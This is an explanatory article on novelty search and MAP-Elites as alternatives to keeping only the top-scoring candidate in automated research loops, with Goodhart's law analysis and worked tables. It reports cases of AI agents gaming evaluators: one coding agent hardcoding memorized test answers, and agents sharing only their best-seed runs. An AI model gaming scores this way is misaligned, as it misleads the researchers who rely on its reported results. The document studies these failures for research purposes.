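# Quality-diversity and novelty search as alternatives to maximizing a research-value score

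## What goes wrong when automated research keeps only the top scorer?

An automated research system is software that carries out parts of scientific or engineering research with little human supervision. Most current systems run on large language models. Such a system proposes ideas or programs, tests them, and selects which to develop further, usually by a research-value score such as a benchmark result or another model's rating of an idea. It typically keeps the candidate with the best score and drops the rest.

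Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of solutions rather than a single top scorer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the goal as solutions that perform well individually and differ from one another as a group. MAP-Elites, the most widely used of these algorithms, stores the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid of features. Novelty search, an older, related method, rewards a candidate for being different from earlier candidates and ignores the score. Whether these methods limit the damage from a bad score is an open question, and the answer depends on the kind of damage.

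### The research loop

The simplest version of the loop is a program search. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) receives a fixed dataset, a scoring script and one file it may edit. It edits the file, runs the script, keeps the change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise, repeating until the budget runs out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized this set-up under the name autoresearch. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 258 speech-recognition transcripts from a Telegram bot that helps people memorize the Quran. The program had to identify which verses a user had recited, divide the noisy transcript between those verses, and reject recordings that were not recitation. The research-value score was the sum of three error terms, one for each task, so lower was better. An empty program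 that always abstained scored 2.0.

Other systems score ideas before anyone tests them in a laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a set of language-model agents that generate scientific hypotheses and run a tournament among them. Each match is a simulated debate between two hypotheses. A Ranking agent picks the winner, and the result updates each hypothesis's Elo rating. (Elo is the rating method from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.) The Elo rating is the research-value score here. It guides which hypotheses receive scientists' time and computing resources, and it measures how well a hypothesis does in argument.

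A system can also select on both forecasts and measured results. In the loop of *Rehearse* (2026), a judge ranks the candidate modifications, and only the top one is trained, then kept or dropped based on its measured result. A good candidate with a poor forecast may therefore never be trained.

These loops produce useful work. The one in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improved all three of its starting recipes with no human intervention during the search. The best of the Quran programs had about one-tenth the error score of the existing hand-built pipeline on unseen data, and it now runs in the product. Selecting on a score is reasonable, but it causes problems when a higher score doesn't serve the researcher's purpose.

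### Proxy, true value and selection pressure

A researcher wants the loop to produce results with true value, such as a program that works for next month's users or a hypothesis that holds up in laboratory tests. True value is slow or expensive to observe, and sometimes nobody can define it precisely. The loop therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true value. The evaluator is whatever assigns the proxy, such as the scoring script in the Quran case or the Ranking agent in Co-Scientist.

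In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the example of a university department that uses publication count as a proxy for research success. At first, both rise together. But time is limited and the count doesn't measure originality, so the department eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper.

A small calculation of Neth's shows how maximizing a proxy can lower true value. A state of the world has two good features, x and y, and its true value is x + y. A limited budget allows only non-negative values of x and y where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best allowed state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. If people can measure only x and maximize it, they end at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, because any y they keep uses budget that could go to x. If they started at x = y = 3, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. It may well rise first, because the unused budget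 lets x reach about 3.58 without lowering y, for a true value of about 6.58. If they started at x = y = 2, true value rises slightly overall, from 4 to about 4.25, so maximizing a proxy is not always harmful, even in a model built to show the harm.

MLE-bench, a benchmark that tests research agents on competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, gives some idea of how much is lost in practice. Agents guide their search by a validation score, but their final standing depends on separate test data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers instead picked each agent's final submission by its test score, which no contestant could do. The share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain came only from changing the final selection, after the agents had produced all their candidates.

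Selection pressure is how strongly the choice of candidates favors high scores, and designers can set it. AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, keeps a population of N candidates and picks the next parent with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where r is the candidate's rank by score (1 is best) and T is a setting called temperature. With ten candidates and T = 1, the top scorer has an 18% chance of becoming the parent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) reports that AIRA2 uses T = 0.2, which would raise that chance to 45%. As T approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%.

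### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. Its simplest model describes what happens to the goal G when someone accepts only candidates whose proxy M is at least some threshold c, and then raises c.

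Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise, and it occurs with every inexact measure. If the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, a candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky error. For example, a system that trains a hundred variants of a model once each will pick a winner whose lead comes partly from its random seed. If quality and noise both follow normal curves of equal width, about half of the winner's lead over the average should disappear on a rerun. The winner is still likely to be better than a variant picked at random.

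Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A model that learned to rate ideas from ordinary research proposals may give its highest score to a proposal unlike any a researcher has written. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language model training, where strong optimization produces outputs of kinds that the evaluator's training data barely covered. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

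Causal Goodhart occurs when a system acts on the measure directly. If careful teams tend to write long reports and ratings favor length, a system can raise its rating by padding its reports without becoming more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which answer length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.

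Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that has its own goals or responds to an incentive. An agent that gets credit for its reported result can privately run a method under many random seeds and share only the best run. Akhbari lists this among documented exploits. Manheim and Garrabrant name the incentive version after a story from colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

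Regressional and extremal effects would appear even if a system sorted a fixed set of candidates only once. A research loop also breeds new candidates from the survivors of each round, a case that Manheim and Garrabrant mention only in a footnote. Offspring can inherit code that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, though they don't inherit a lucky seed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes another risk of repetition, which is that an agent that queries the same validation data every round can overfit to those samples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues doubt that this explains the losses on MLE-bench. When they fixed the data splits and hid the labels from the agents, performance kept improving with more computing time, and they concluded that noisy evaluation had caused most of what earlier work called overfitting.

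Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing harder for a wrong reward lowers the true reward. Across thousands of small simulated decision problems, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. These problems were grid worlds and random mazes of states with randomly drawn rewards, so the percentage does not carry over to research scores, but it suggests that the harm is common without being inevitable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how likely very large errors are. Pushing the measure too far is either useless for the goal or harmful to it, and long tails favor harm. A benchmark with an exploitable flaw looks like the long-tailed case, because most programs get roughly the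 score they deserve, but a rare one gets a superb score by exploiting the flaw.

### The gap belongs to the evaluator

Akhbari's formal vocabulary for automated research systems uses q for true quality and e for the evaluator. A system performs one large maximization. It returns the product of the run with the highest e among all the runs its budget allows, without observing q. The proxy-quality gap is the absolute difference between e and q, after the system's designers have reduced each to a single number. Akhbari treats both this gap and reward hacking as properties of e, not of the agents that do the searching.

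Akhbari separates two problems behind the complaint that research systems lack taste. A system may propose too few new ideas, in which case a different model or different starting ideas should help. Or it may propose good ideas but score them badly, in which case it needs a better evaluator. If the evaluator is miscalibrated, searching harder returns poor work with high scores, however good the proposals were.

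This account seems right about where the flaw is, but it leaves open how much of the flaw a given search will find. Akhbari acknowledges that the more runs a system ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator overstates the quality of the top one, so two systems with the same evaluator can show different gaps. The proposer matters too. Under the same scoring script, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded between 19 and 41 verse identifiers, largely memorized answers, into its program in each of three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded none in its three. Askarbekuly and colleagues then added a hidden test set, stopped showing the agents the expected answers, and made two other changes, and the memorization vanished. That fits Akhbari's account, but because they made all four changes at once, we can't tell which ones stopped the memorization.

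The damage therefore depends on both the evaluator and how strongly the search optimizes for its scores. A new rule for keeping candidates can change how strongly the search optimizes, but it doesn't fix the evaluator's flaws.

### Deception is a different failure

A score can also rank finished work correctly and still be a bad guide to unfinished work. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this deception. Improving the score step by step leads to a dead end, even though the highest scores go to the work people want. The invented numbers below compare deception with Goodhart's law.

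| Candidate | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, fully tuned | 80 | 80 |
| New method, first working draft | 70 | 70 |
| New method, fully tuned | 95 | 95 |
| Program that memorized the test answers | 99 | 10 |

Suppose the search is at the old method, and the only way to the tuned new method is through its first draft. A loop that keeps only improvements discards the draft and stays at the old method's score of 80. It gets stuck even though the score matches the true value of every method involved, so the proxy-quality gap is zero. The memorizing program is instead a case of Goodhart's law, because the search can reach it but the researcher shouldn't want it to. If the researcher would be delighted to be handed the candidate with the highest possible score, the problem was deception rather than Goodhart's law.

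Not every research problem is deceptive. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents and found that a simple greedy hill-climber nearly matched the best agent, which searched a branching tree of alternatives. Its analysis suggests that greedy search does well when opportunities for improvement are dense, and that broader search helps when they are sparse.

Novelty search began as a remedy for deception, and quality-diversity methods grew out of the same work. The table shows why they might succeed, because a search that stores the draft for being unlike the old method can still tune it later. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that discovers algorithms, already organizes its stored programs partly along MAP-Elites lines. The newer proposal is that a varied archive also protects against Goodhart's law, but this does not follow from any success against deception. A search strong enough to get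 past the draft and reach 95 is also more likely to find the program at 99, which the score ranks first. If archives help with a bad score, they must do so in some other way. They may ease the pressure on the score or preserve good candidates until a better test is available, but evidence that archives overcome deception does not establish either effect, so each would have to be tested separately.

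## How does novelty search work, and what was it built to solve?

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) to get around deception. Most search programs follow an objective function, which scores how close a candidate is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley objected that this score doesn't necessarily reward the intermediate results that lead to the goal, which they call stepping stones.

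Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first every controller falls over. A score for distance traveled favors the robot that falls farthest, which probably isn't a step toward walking. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically and then topples gets no credit for the swing, although walking requires it. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling. After it has found a few, only a robot that stays up for a while counts as new.

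### The algorithm

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Novelty search changes which candidates count as better.

The designer first chooses a descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it stopped. Two robots with very different neural networks have the same descriptor if they stop at the same position.

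The program then computes the novelty ρ of each new candidate x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor of x by descriptor, drawn from both the current population and an archive of past candidates. The designer picks the distance measure and the number k, which was 15 in the 2011 experiments. Novelty is therefore the mean distance to the k nearest neighbors. (The published formula starts its sum at i = 0, which changes nothing if the zeroth neighbor is the candidate itself, at distance zero.)

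If ρ(x) is above a threshold, ρ_min, the candidate enters the archive permanently. The archive keeps the search from repeatedly returning to the same places, because places robots have visited still count as visited after the population moves on. The most novel candidates become parents of the next generation. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

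An example shows how novelty search differs from following the objective. Suppose a maze's goal is at (5, 5), behind a wall. Two earlier robots stopped at (3, 4) and (4, 3), in a dead end near the goal, and a third never left the start at (8, 0). Let k = 2 and ρ_min = 3, with straight-line distance. Two new robots then finish their runs.

| New robot stops at | Distance to goal | Distances to two nearest neighbors | Novelty |
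|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 1.4 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 7.1 | 5 and 5 | 5 |

Objective-based search breeds from the robot at (4, 4) and goes deeper into the dead end. Novelty search breeds from the robot at (0, 0), the farthest of all five from the goal, and archives it. This was the right choice if the only way around the wall passes through that corner, although the algorithm had no information about the route. The reward for reaching that corner falls quickly. The next robot to stop nearby, at (0, 1), has a novelty of only 2.6, too low for the archive, and one that then stops at (1, 0) gets 1.2.

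Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that novelty is not just another objective. An objective describes where the search should go, while novelty favors no particular region and changes with every discovery. The distinction is fair, but they also describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, and it can fail to identify them.

### Mazes and a walking robot

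The 2011 experiments compared novelty search with objective-based search under identical settings. Both used NEAT, which evolves neural networks from small ones by adding neurons and connections over time. Each network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Objective-based search scored a robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used the finishing position as the descriptor. A control version gave every robot a random score.

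Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on two mazes, allowing up to 250,000 evaluations per run, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt. Both mazes had dead ends that led toward the goal. In the hard one, a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it.

| | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
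| Medium maze: mean evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze: mean evaluations when solved | 35,109 | – | – |

On the hard maze, the objective guided the search no better than random numbers did. This is a very clear demonstration of deception, because the score peaked at the goal the experimenters wanted to reach.

In the more demanding walking experiment, a simulated robot with six controllable joint movements had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and it could sense only whether each foot was on the ground. The objective was the squared distance from the start, and the descriptor recorded the robot's position once per second. Across 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, and those from objective-based search walked 2.88 meters. The best robot from novelty search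 walked 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 meters for the best from objective-based search. More than 40% of the objective-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, which is the local optimum described in the falling-robot example.

These results are strong, but "ignoring the objective" slightly overstates them. Both descriptors record position, which the objectives also measure. A robot that walks farther than any before it ends up somewhere new, so the novelty measure rewards long walks even though distance isn't the explicit goal. Lehman and Stanley advise that a novelty measure must distinguish the kinds of behavior the experimenter cares about, so choosing one takes some knowledge of what a good result would look like.

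### Where novelty search did badly

The original mazes were fully enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now score as novel by wandering across open ground in a slightly different direction each time, which required no skill at getting around walls. Objective-based search solved it in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different, so the result is no reason to return to the objective. It does show how much novelty search's earlier success depended on the walls. A space of research ideas or computer programs probably resembles the open maze more than the closed one, since two programs can differ in endless pointless ways.

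Changes to the descriptor mostly did less harm. Recording 200 positions along the route, which made the descriptor 400 numbers long, caused no significant loss of performance. A four-by-four grid over the maze, which let the program distinguish only 16 behaviors, roughly tripled the evaluations needed, to about 117,000. The search did worst when Lehman and Stanley used the objective itself as the descriptor. It described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so it rewarded unusual scores, and it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of the maze looked identical if they were equally far from the goal, so a robot at a useful stepping stone could go unrewarded because others had reached a dead end at the same distance. A research system that distinguished its programs only by benchmark score would lose information in the same way.

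Novelty search also becomes less effective as problems get harder. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on every maze, this time evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search or random selection, and it coped better with the harder ones. But all three methods got worse as the shortest route to the goal grew longer, and they reliably solved hardly any of the mazes where that route exceeded 80 steps.

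Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its most promising results to an objective-based search for tuning, or rewarding novelty and the objective together. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both found more exact ones.

### Picbreeder

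The broader case against objectives draws heavily on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how a user chose the most appealing of 15 images and the software produced a new generation from it. Users could publish their results for others to continue from. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its brightness or color. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years.

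Some of these images looked like recognizable things, including a skull, a butterfly and a car, but their ancestors usually didn't resemble them. The skull descends from pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose those pictures weren't trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether the same software could find such images again on purpose. They took six Picbreeder images as targets and replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target, computed from the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighboring pixels. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run. They counted a run as a success if its score passed 0.75 out of 1, a level at which they judged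 the copy reasonable by eye.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations when successful | Generations in original discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

The successful copies also came from needlessly complex networks. The original crescent's network had 7 connections, while the copies' networks averaged about 26. Woolley and Stanley argue that rewarding small gains in resemblance produces a patchwork network, because each gain adds a little structure to fix one part of the picture.

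They also address the objection that their similarity score was too crude. The ancestors of the original eye look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a more accurate score would have rated them even lower. On this view, the problem is judging unfinished work by its resemblance to the finished thing, and measuring that resemblance more accurately makes the problem worse.

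### The argument from stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman extend this reasoning well beyond software in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, quoted at length in reading notes by the arts network FoAM. They accept objectives for modest goals, where the next step is visible, but object to them for ambitious goals, whose stepping stones tend to look unrelated to the goal. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for other purposes long before anyone used them to build a computer, and radar used microwave technology before ovens did. More generally, they claim that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind". They recommend collecting stepping stones by keeping whatever is new and interesting, because nobody can tell which piece will turn out to matter.

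The book applies this to choosing scientific projects. Funders usually want reviewers to agree that a proposal is good, but Stanley and Lehman think agreement may show only that the proposal repeats what everyone already believes. They would reserve some money for proposals that split the reviewers, because strong disagreement among experts suggests that something interesting is going on. They also distrust "importance" as a criterion. A moderately important result may not lead to a very important one, so picking projects by importance can mislead funders just as the distance score can mislead a search in the maze.

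This is an argument by analogy, and reviewers may also disagree because a proposal is vague or their ratings are noisy. A funder who rewarded disagreement would fund some of those proposals along with the bold ones.

The book also conflates deception with Goodhart's law. Its chapter on social measures retells the story of the cobra bounty and blames such failures on deception. But the bounty wasn't deceptive in the way the maze was, because nobody wanted the farmed cobras that maximized it. Collecting stepping stones would not have fixed the bounty, because a search for novel ways to earn it would have counted cobra farming as a discovery.

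### Does one missed target condemn objectives in general?

Woolley and Stanley doubt that the algorithm caused the Picbreeder failure, because the same algorithm had originally produced the images. The skull took 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in all, while each failed attempt to recreate it went through 4.5 million.

But the 1,100 images are only the lineage that happened to end in a skull, and leave out everything else that Picbreeder's users bred. The experimenters also chose their targets after seeing what had turned up, and finding something good is much easier than finding one particular thing named in advance. Picbreeder's users can't find a target named in advance either. Woolley and Stanley say that recreating the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a fixed target often find the site frustrating. They acknowledge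 the point by suggesting that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting images rather than any single one.

Most research objectives are also less strict than a target picture. The pixel score accepts only close copies of one image, while a score for speech-recognition error accepts any program with few errors, and many different programs may qualify. An objective with many solutions can still be deceptive, but failure to reproduce one image is weak evidence of how often that happens.

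Picbreeder also relied on evaluation. People judged every generation by its appeal, and their tastes differed. The experiment therefore compares a single fixed similarity score with many human judgments of what looks promising. That supports having a variety of evaluators at least as well as it supports having no objective. The history of technology fits the same interpretation, since the engineers who built radar had a goal, even though they weren't trying to invent the microwave oven.

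*Abandoning Objectives* calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. By that definition, every such failure is a case of deception, so deception can't also explain the failure. The maze experiments don't depend on this definition, because the dead ends are visible in the maze. For the skull, there is weaker evidence that the objective itself was at fault.

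Later work co-authored by Lehman and Stanley weakens the strong claim further. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained networks to output the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The networks reproduced the image, which objective-based evolution had never come close to doing. The skull was therefore reachable as an objective with a different search method.

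The same study also supports a weaker but perhaps more interesting claim, that two networks with the same output can differ in how well they serve as a starting point for further work. Each neuron in these networks computes a pattern that researchers can display as a picture. The trained networks split single concepts across several disconnected parts and mixed them with unrelated concepts. The network from Picbreeder had a much cleaner structure, and changing its weights varied meaningful features of the image more readily. A score based only on output can't reflect that difference. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's search is superior, and they present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) questions the remedy itself, arguing for solving deceptive problems with objectives and no explicit mechanism for keeping candidates diverse.

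The remaining claim is that, for some objectives, a measure of resemblance to a distant goal can be useless or even harmful as a guide to the early steps. One can't tell in advance from the quality of the measure whether this will happen. It doesn't follow that a research group should stop measuring its results.

### Minimal criteria and open-ended search

If robots can earn endless novelty by wandering outside the maze, one way to stop rewarding them is a minimal criterion, a threshold that a candidate must pass to stay in the search. Above the threshold, a higher score brings no advantage. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from biology, where an organism must reproduce to continue its line but can live in almost any way that allows this. They suggest that such a threshold could shrink the space of behaviors in problems that don't naturally limit it.

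In research, a minimal criterion might keep every program that runs without errors and beats the existing baseline. This uses the score again, but only as a pass/fail test. In Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold model, the damage comes from raising the threshold for acceptance, and a minimal criterion keeps that threshold low. A program that exploits the score can still pass, but it gains nothing from an extremely high score.

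The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, uses a minimal criterion to choose problems instead of solutions. It evolves environments, such as obstacle courses, together with agents that learn to handle them. New environments are variations on existing ones, and POET admits a variation only if the current agents find it neither too easy nor too hard, because they would learn nothing from either extreme. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that the environments grow more diverse and complex in response to the agents' weaknesses, and that a solution learned in one may transfer to another. Each agent trains to score well in its own environment, but the system as a whole has no final environment to solve.

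That makes POET an example of open-ended search, which should keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed end goal. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Lehman and Stanley required only that a search continually produce novelty, though they conceded that a maze search could do this forever with robots that stop in slightly different places, which would not be impressive.

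Sheth and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Hughes and colleagues (2024), which requires that an observer find the results both novel and learnable. Let Mₜ be the observer's predictive model given everything the system has produced up to time t, and let L(Mₜ, A) be its error in predicting a result A.

- Novel: for any times t < t′, there is a later time t\* at which the expected error L(Mₜ, A at t\*) exceeds L(Mₜ, A at t′). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
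- Learnable: for any t < t′ < t\*, the expected error L(Mₜ, A at t\*) exceeds L(Mₜ′, A at t\*). Seeing more of the past always helps to predict the future.

The learnability condition rules out television static, because watching an hour of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. But neither condition refers to true value, so a system could satisfy both with a stream of surprising, intelligible and useless results.

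### The score returns at the end

Novelty search can't overfit the score as long as the descriptor doesn't include it, because a lucky random seed or a flaw in the scoring script then has no effect on which candidates the search breeds from. But the search produces a large collection of candidates, and someone has to choose from it.

In the maze this was easy, because the program could check whether a robot had stopped within five units of the goal, which was all anyone wanted. Researchers rarely have a check that measures exactly what they want. If novelty search had found all four candidates in the earlier table of invented scores, a researcher who picked the one with the highest score would choose the program that memorized the test answers.

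## How does MAP-Elites work, and how do AI research systems use it?

MAP-Elites uses the score throughout the search, but only to compare candidates of the same kind. Lehman and Stanley tried something similar in 2011, with a hybrid that rewarded novelty and also ranked each candidate against its 15 nearest neighbors. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, recount the reasoning that making butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers all compete on speed does nothing to produce the fastest butterfly. MAP-Elites is simpler than the hybrid because its kinds, called cells, are fixed in advance. The best candidate found so far in each cell is called its elite.

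MAP-Elites was designed to map what is possible. An engineer might want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, partly to see how much extra weight reduces speed. A drug company might want the most effective molecule at each size and production cost.

### The algorithm

The designer supplies one function that scores a candidate and another that returns its descriptor, a list of features such as a robot's height, weight and energy use. The designer then splits each feature into ranges, and every combination of ranges is a cell. The search proceeds as follows.

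1. Generate some random candidates, measure the score and descriptor of each, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and take its elite as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with random changes, or combine it with another elite, to make a child.
4. Measure the child's score and descriptor.
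5. If the child's cell is empty, store the child. If the cell has an elite, replace it only if the child scores higher. Otherwise discard the child.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the whole map.

The draw in step 2 doesn't depend on the score, so an elite with a score of 20 is as likely to become a parent as one with a score of 95. The score matters in step 5, where the child has to beat at most one other candidate.

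MAP-Elites keeps only an archive, while novelty search also needs a population. In novelty search, the reward for reaching a region changes as other candidates land nearby. In MAP-Elites, a candidate's cell depends on its own features, and the score it must beat there can only go up. Mouret and Clune consider this predictability a major advantage. MAP-Elites also needs less computation, because the program looks up one cell instead of computing distances to every other candidate.

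Some cells may never fill, because physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight or the search may fail to find one. The designer can't fill a chosen cell directly, because the program can determine a candidate's features only after building or running it.

### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage, one of the two main numbers researchers use to describe an archive, is the share of cells that contain a candidate, whatever its quality. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, while others divide by the total number of cells in the grid.

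The QD-score (QD stands for quality-diversity) adds up the scores of all the elites. In the notation of *GAE* (2026), a paper on evolving programs for scientific discovery, an archive A has a QD-score of

QD(A) = Σ f(A[c]) × 1[A[c] ≠ ∅], summed over all cells c

Here A[c] is the elite in cell c and f is its score. The second factor is 1 if the cell has an elite and 0 if it is empty. The QD-score can't fall during a run, because every accepted candidate either fills an empty cell or improves on an elite. This assumes no score is negative, since a candidate with a score of −5 would lower the total by filling an empty cell. Researchers therefore adjust negative scores before adding them.

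The QD-score is the sum of the elites' proxy scores. Two elites that score 50 contribute as much as one that scores 100, so a high QD-score doesn't show that the search found anything excellent. Any flaws in the proxy also affect the QD-score.

### A worked example with nine cells

Suppose a research agent is improving a program that scores between 0 and 100. The descriptors are code length and running time, each split into three ranges. The example reuses the tuned old method (80), the first draft of the new method (70) and the tuned new method (95) from the earlier table of invented scores.

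| Step | New program | Score | Length, running time | Result | Filled cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old method, fully tuned | 80 | Medium, medium | Stored in an empty cell | 1 | 80 |
| 2 | Old method, shortened | 74 | Short, medium | Stored in an empty cell | 2 | 154 |
| 3 | Old method, one setting changed | 78 | Medium, medium | Discarded, because 80 is higher | 2 | 154 |
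| 4 | New method, first draft | 70 | Long, slow | Stored in an empty cell | 3 | 224 |
| 5 | New method, partly tuned | 83 | Long, slow | Replaces the first draft | 3 | 237 |
| 6 | New method, fully tuned | 95 | Long, medium | Stored in an empty cell | 4 | 332 |

The final map has a coverage of 4 out of 9, or 44%.

| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 74 | – |
| Medium | – | 80 | – |
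| Long | – | 95 | 83 |

The first draft has the lowest score in the table, 70, but it stays in the archive because no other program is both long and slow. The program from step 3 scores 78 but is discarded because another program of the same kind scores higher. After step 4 the archive has three elites, so the first draft has a one-in-three chance of being the next parent. Its descendants reach a score of 95.

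The draft was also lucky that its descriptor differed from the old method's. If it had been of medium length and speed too, it would have had to beat the old method's score of 80, and MAP-Elites would have discarded it, as a loop that keeps only improvements does. The archive protects an unfinished idea from higher-scoring finished ones only if the descriptor places them in different cells.

### Evidence on deceptive problems

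Mouret and Clune first tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to report whether objects appeared in both halves of an eight-pixel image. Their map had 512 × 512 cells, and its descriptors were each network's connection cost and modularity. They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, the 2011 hybrid and a standard evolutionary algorithm that selected only on performance. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations.

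MAP-Elites covered more of the map than any of the other algorithms. Surprisingly, its best network was also better than the one found by the algorithm that searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune think this is probably because the problem is deceptive. They also traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites and found that the lineages passed through many regions of the map, as one would expect if elites in one cell act as stepping stones to another. They describe the data as preliminary.

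Feiden and Garcke (2023) tested deception more directly in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*. They generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. An agent that failed to reach the goal in 72 steps was scored on how close it finished to the goal, so it could score well by ending in a nearby dead end. They ran each method on every maze with six random seeds. The table gives the average number of mazes solved out of 100. Its last column also counts mazes where a method found a solution but later lost it.

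| Method | Solved at the end of the run | Solved at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7 | 60 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7 | 64.2 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty and reward | 21.9 | 63.5 |
| MAP-Elites, three descriptors | 86.8 to 87.8 | Same |
| Voronoi-Elites, four descriptors | 89.5 to 94.2 | Same |

Soft actor-critic is a common reinforcement learning method. An evolution strategy tries random changes to a network's weights, then moves the weights toward the changes that worked. Feiden and Garcke conclude that MAP-Elites is well suited to deceptive rewards, and the results support this conclusion.

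But the first column exaggerates the benefit of diversity. The reward-only evolution strategy found a solution in 60 mazes but still had one at the end in fewer than 18. Saving the best network would have recovered the rest without cells or descriptors. The strategy would then have solved about 27 fewer mazes than MAP-Elites. The comparison didn't include a standard evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes and selects only on the score, so some of that difference may come from how the methods generate new networks.

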